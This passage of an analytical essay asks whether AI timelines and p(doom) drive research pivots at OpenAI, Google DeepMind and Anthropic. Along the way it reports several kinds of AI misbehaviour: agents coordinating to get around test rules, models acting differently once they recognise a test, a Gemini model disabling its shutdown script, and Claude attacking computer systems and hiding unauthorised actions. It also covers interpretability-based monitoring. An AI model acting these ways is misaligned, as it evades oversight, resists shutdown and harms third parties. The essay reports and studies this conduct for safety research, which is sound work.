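| Twice as likely | 18% |
| Equally likely | 10% |
| Half as likely | 5% |

A pessimist can defend the first row by pointing out that the agents worked together to get around restrictions. Someone else can defend the last row by arguing that early, visible failures frighten companies into taking precautions, so a world with such failures is safer than one where misaligned AI stays hidden. Nobody can measure the ratio, because that would require a sample of worlds to compare.

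Misbehaviour can settle narrower questions more clearly. Before the break-in, a person could reasonably have doubted that large groups of agents would coordinate against a test's rules without anyone telling them to. Forecasters could record predictions about more questions of this kind, such as how often next year's models will try to disable a monitor, and see whether people with a high or low p(doom) predict more accurately. This would test their understanding of how hard alignment is, but not the last step from misbehaviour to extinction.

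Cotra thinks METR's assessment, which is evidence about the speed of AI progress, matters more for judging the danger from AI than any other news in about two years, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Many people raise their p(doom) when their timelines shorten, so beliefs about timelines can change estimates of p(doom), which are harder to test and have been tested less.

A researcher may not need a precise p(doom). In the earlier example, a pessimist who gave humanity a 5% chance of survival preferred the slow theory, and an optimist who gave it 90% preferred the quick monitor. With the same figures, the preference switches at a survival chance of about 12%, or a p(doom) of about 88%. Researchers whose p(doom) is 10%, 30% or 80% would all choose the monitor, so they wouldn't need to agree on the number to make this decision.

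## What research groups say when they change direction

One way to find out whether AI timelines affect what people work on is to look at research groups that changed direction and published their reasons. Those reasons fall into four kinds: when the group expects powerful AI, how current AI systems behave, how an earlier method turned out, and the group's own skills, resources and incentives.

Belief in a short timeline affected a group's decision only if the group would have decided differently had it expected a longer one. The belief may also affect just part of a decision, such as how fast to move, while something else determines the direction.

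Three groups have explained such decisions in some detail. OpenAI, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), announced a team that would try to solve the alignment of superhuman AI in four years. In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind said it had given up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The table sorts their main reasons:

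| Kind of reason | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected arrival date | Superintelligence could arrive this decade | AGI might be two to five years away | Wants results within about 18 months |
| Behaviour of AI systems | Today's models are good enough for many experiments | Models now misbehave in ways worth studying | Real incidents, and reasoning that is harder to read |
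| Earlier method | Human supervision won't work on superhuman AI | Reverse-engineering made disappointing progress | A complete account of a model has proved difficult |
| Group's position | Had computing power to commit | Had skills that suit other safety problems | Has to monitor its own models and explain what they do |

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

OpenAI set itself a deadline of July 2027 because it believed superintelligence "could arrive this decade". It promised the team working to that deadline 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years.

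OpenAI's plan is the clearest case of a timeline shaping research. If OpenAI had expected superintelligence in 2060, it would have had little reason to hurry or to commit so much computing power at once. But it might well have chosen the same problem, which will arise whenever superintelligence is built. Developers were training models on people's ratings of their answers, and OpenAI argued that people can't reliably supervise AI much smarter than they are.

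The deadline did not lead OpenAI to choose quick fixes. It planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a vast amount of computing power. This would take three steps:

1. Develop a training method in which AI helps people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone.
2. Check the resulting system by automatically searching for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal activity.
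3. Deliberately train misaligned models, to see whether the checks catch them.

OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet". It said the team was aiming at superintelligence instead of the easier target of AGI because it was unsure how fast AI would develop over the next few years. So the group with the most explicit deadline chose speculative work on systems nobody had built.

Part of the case for automating alignment research depended on how suddenly AI would improve rather than when, so it also applies for someone who expects a sudden takeoff in 2045. In AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast episode from the same month, Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, called a fast takeoff "reasonably likely". He thought that if AI improved a lot from week to week, only automated researchers doing thousands of years' worth of work each week could keep up.

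The plan's goal was speculative, but it also included experiments that researchers could run straight away. For instance, they could plant a subtle flaw in a good answer, train a model to tell the two versions apart, and then check whether the model's critiques of the flawed version mention the flaw. If the model can pick out the flawed version 90% of the time but mentions the flaw in only 60% of its critiques, it is detecting problems that it doesn't report. Leike called this difference the "discriminator-critique gap", and he liked the test because it doesn't require an expert who already knows the right answer.

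OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than eleven months after announcing it. Both of its leaders had left that week. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike complained safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. Four days later, a second Fortune article (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team had never received the computing power it was promised.

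None of these explanations involves superintelligence turning out to be further away. Leike thought OpenAI was "long overdue" in getting serious about AGI. The dispute was about resources and priorities, and a company can announce a short timeline but still give its computing power to other work. The fourth kind of reason therefore explains the end of the team much better than the first.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have been smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If the total grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of it.

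### Google DeepMind gives up on full reverse-engineering

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had hoped to work out, piece by piece, how a neural network produces its outputs. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which were supposed to make the pieces easier to find.

A network's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a single number often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe this list using a few "features" from a large dictionary, and to rebuild the list from them. Researchers hoped each feature would match one concept a person could recognise.

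The team measured its progress by how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the original activity with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would be good enough, or what an autoencoder with that score could do. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the team's leader, says he learned little in the first half of that year. He learned more once the team tried autoencoders on specific tasks:

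| Task | How sparse autoencoders did |
|---|---|
| Building classifiers that still work on unfamiliar data | Mostly no better than simpler methods |
| Making a model forget something it has learned | Poorly |
| Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested | No better than a simpler method |
| Finding out that a model represents which people and things it has facts about | Well |
| Uncovering a goal that researchers had hidden in a model | Well |

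Although autoencoders were useful when researchers didn't know what they were looking for, simpler tools usually worked at least as well when they did. Google DeepMind notes one partial exception, a classifier for personal information, but even there the autoencoder performed worse than simpler tools on English-only data.

The third task comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, the rate of bad behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team recorded the model's internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and took the difference, which researchers call a steering vector. When they subtracted this vector from the activity during the tests, the model behaved badly about 8% of the time.

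Nanda points out that the experiment needed a model capable enough to recognise tests, and such models hardly existed a year earlier. He also notes that it worked without anyone understanding most of what was happening inside the model. The 8% figure is somewhat uncertain because the subtraction might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team doubts that it did but thinks researchers should check for it.

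The team now starts from a real goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests, and looks for a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that indicates progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first. In one case, a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

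### Would the team have changed course with a longer timeline?

Google DeepMind's team listed the beliefs its argument depends on, including that making AGI go well is the main priority and that research should pay off within about ten years. The team is uncertain when AGI will arrive, but considers arrival in the next two to five years likely enough to value work that pays off by then. It says someone confident in very long timelines won't share all of its urgency.

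But the team also believes that researchers make faster progress with regular feedback, and considers this enough on its own to justify some of the general approach. For exploratory projects, it recommends following one's curiosity for about two weeks and then looking for a task that confirms the result. Researchers can continue after that if they have a reason to.

A made-up example shows why this could be right however far away AGI is. Suppose 5% of research directions are good, and two weeks of work is enough to recognise half of the good ones. A researcher who tries 26 directions in a year has a 48% chance of recognising at least one good direction. A researcher who spends six months on each of two directions, and always recognises a good one, has a 10% chance, and neither figure depends on when AGI arrives.

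The result depends on how quickly researchers can recognise a good idea. If two weeks is enough to recognise fewer than about 8% of the good directions, the slow researcher does better. Ngo's objection to demanding a payoff within ten years is strongest here, since the most important discoveries may be the ones that look unpromising for longest. The team accepts that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do. The team wants some of the field to continue such work, and regards full reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several.

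The timeline matters more to the choice of what to study, because AGI is less likely to resemble today's models if it arrives in 20 years rather than three. The team replies that learning to understand the newest models is a fairly robust strategy even if the technology later changes. This is a reasonable answer, but it needs more defending if the timeline is long.

The team is also not entirely consistent about how much timelines matter. It plays them down in its list of beliefs, but bases its closing advice to other researchers on the state of today's models and the claim that "AGI timelines are plausibly relatively short". Nanda gives no date for AGI in his talk. He describes choosing projects by asking whether they would help AGI go well, whether they are on the critical path, whether they suit interpretability researchers, and whether today's models allow a good experiment. A timeline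 forecast could influence the answers to the first two questions even if no one mentions it.

The timing suggests that a shortening of timelines didn't cause the change. The team changed direction during 2025. Kokotajlo's timelines lengthened for much of that year, and by October many people were gloomy about AI progress. If the team had just been following the community's mood, it should have become more patient. It may have had its own view of timelines, or thought that even the later dates left too little time for the old plan.

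The team would probably have changed its method even with a 20-year timeline, because it was disappointed with the old method and better experiments had become possible. But it might not have so strongly preferred work that would be useful within five years.

The team also denies that it changed course to prove its usefulness to Google, saying it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term work. Its better evidence is that people outside AI companies, who had no need to please Google, had argued for a similar approach. Some of them share the team's concern about short timelines, so their agreement is weaker evidence of whether timelines mattered.

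### Whether the old method really failed

A group can be sincerely mistaken about its reasons. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field, including himself, misread the evidence that neural networks are hard to understand.

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they believed in "superposition", the theory that a network that runs out of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones, so people have to untangle it before they can study it. One of the main examples was InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames ordinary design problems and weak tools for this. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in a version with the same size and training data but later design improvements.

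If Cammarata is right, the failure of sparse autoencoders is weak evidence against reverse-engineering in general, because the neurons may not have needed untangling. He calls this a working hypothesis, and being able to interpret individual neurons is far from enough to predict how a large model will behave. He also works for a company that benefits if interpretability has a future, just as Google DeepMind's team works for one that benefits from practical tools.

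His argument does suggest that a team that quickly gives up a method because progress is slow may never find out whether the method itself was wrong or only its first version. Researchers accept that risk more easily when they expect short timelines.

### Anthropic turns to problems in current models

Anthropic's interpretability team also used to have a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey says the team has shifted its priorities over the past year towards research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

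Lindsey's first reason is that people at the company need interpretability now. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did, and they may not be able to learn this from its outputs alone. The team has put a lot of work into these investigations and into explaining the results to the public.

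The other problem is that models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore wants better ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. A commenter saw heavy reliance on readable reasoning as a weakness of Hobbhahn's plan for short timelines.

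New methods have also made the quick work more attractive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a piece of internal activity in writing, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. The reward depends only on how accurately the activity is rebuilt, so nothing directly trains the descriptions to be true or easy to understand. They still became more informative during training.

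Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its written output didn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, by December 2026 tools that translate internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors on Anthropic's deployed models, though they were not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

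Most of the new priorities would still make sense if AGI were 20 years away. A company whose model has just attacked someone's computer needs an explanation this month, and a monitor that depends on readable reasoning works less well whenever that reasoning becomes harder to read. The priorities also can't be mainly a response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, because METR published it only four weeks before Lindsey's update. Anthropic's staff did know about the acceleration earlier, though.

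A timeline could still have influenced how much long-term research the team was willing to give up. If it had expected to have 20 years, it might have hired more people for the investigations while keeping its original plan. The team has kept some basic science on how models think and how training shapes their behaviour in new situations. But people who think AI research may be largely automated by 2028 would also be likely to set an 18-month limit, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the incidents or an unstated forecast influenced that choice more.

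Leaders of the same company have also used lack of time as an argument for ambitious interpretability. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that researchers would understand the inner workings of AI "before models reach an overwhelming level of power", and he treated the approach of powerful AI as a reason to pursue that understanding faster. People can therefore use a short deadline to argue for either finishing the ambitious project or giving it up, depending on how close they think it is to working.

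A high p(doom) can lead a group away from technical research even without a short timeline. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute shifted from technical research to public communication in 2024. Two of its leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, have a very high p(doom) but don't claim to know when superhuman AI will arrive. Someone with those beliefs has reason to ask governments to stop AI development whether the danger is five years away or 25.

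### How many people these decisions affect

So few people work in this field that a few decisions can change it noticeably. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worked on the kind of interpretability that Google DeepMind's team now recommends. Lindsey's team at Anthropic had five people when Google DeepMind described its work in late 2025. That is 8% to 17% of the estimate, so one team leader's choice could noticeably change the figures for the whole agenda.

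The estimate doesn't show that 30 to 60 people changed direction. One of the projects listed under the agenda tested whether researchers could find a hidden goal in a model, and Google DeepMind's team cited it as an example of work it admired. Some researchers were evidently doing this kind of work before anyone announced a pivot. A change in the figures from one year to the next could come from new researchers, existing researchers doing new work, or a new label for the same work.

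A large quick agenda also doesn't mean that slow ones are shrinking. To show that short timelines had narrowed the field, the reviewers would need to count the people working on slow agendas, such as agent foundations, in the same way over several years. Those people's share of the field would be more informative than their number, because a growing field can gain theorists every year while theory becomes a smaller part of it.

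In 2025, Google DeepMind's team wanted more interpretability researchers to change direction because it had the impression that most still preferred curiosity-driven basic science, though it admitted this was hard to judge. In AE Studio's 2024 survey, alignment researchers were more enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability than about theory, but many who chose interpretability may have been thinking of slow, basic research.

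### Influences that groups may not mention

Groups seldom explain a change of direction as fully as these did. One reader thanked Nanda for writing about it because "Most people pivot quietly." The published cases may therefore not be typical. A team may be more likely to explain a move it made for a good technical reason, which is useful to colleagues, than one it made because a grant ran out.

Groups also write these explanations for an audience. Google DeepMind's team was inviting other researchers to join it, so it had a reason to emphasise arguments that would convince people whatever their timelines. Those arguments can be sincere and correct without being what changed the team's mind. People are also poor judges of what they would have done in different circumstances, and a researcher who likes the new work will easily believe they would have chosen it anyway.

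Hiring can change a group's direction even if none of its members change their minds. Suppose a team of ten loses two people a year and replaces them only with people who want to do quick work. After three years, about half of the original members will be gone. The manager may have preferred those applicants because they seemed practical in an office where everyone expects AGI soon, but the group would not mention timelines in any announcement.

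Grant length can have a similar effect. A funder that pays for two years of work at a time encourages two-year projects, whatever the applicants believe about AGI. The funder might have chosen two years because it expects AGI soon, or because grants are often that long.

Commercial pressure is particularly hard to separate from urgency about AGI. Anthropic sells access to Claude and was preparing to sell shares when Lindsey published the update. Better monitors and convincing explanations of incidents would help its business even if nobody there worried about AGI, but a safety researcher with a three-year timeline would want them too. Comparing company teams with university groups might help, since academics have no product to defend. If academics with long timelines made the same change once they had access to capable models, that access would explain the change better than timelines or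 profit would.

The sudden shortening of timelines in November 2026 provides another opportunity to test whether beliefs about timelines affect which projects groups choose. Most groups didn't get a new method or a new kind of model that month, but many of their members read METR's assessment. If those groups start noticeably shorter projects in early 2027 than they did in autumn 2025, when the mood about AI progress was gloomy, their beliefs about timelines will be a more likely cause than in any of these cases. Researchers would have to compare the projects' planned lengths and allow for better coding tools, which make the same project quicker to finish.
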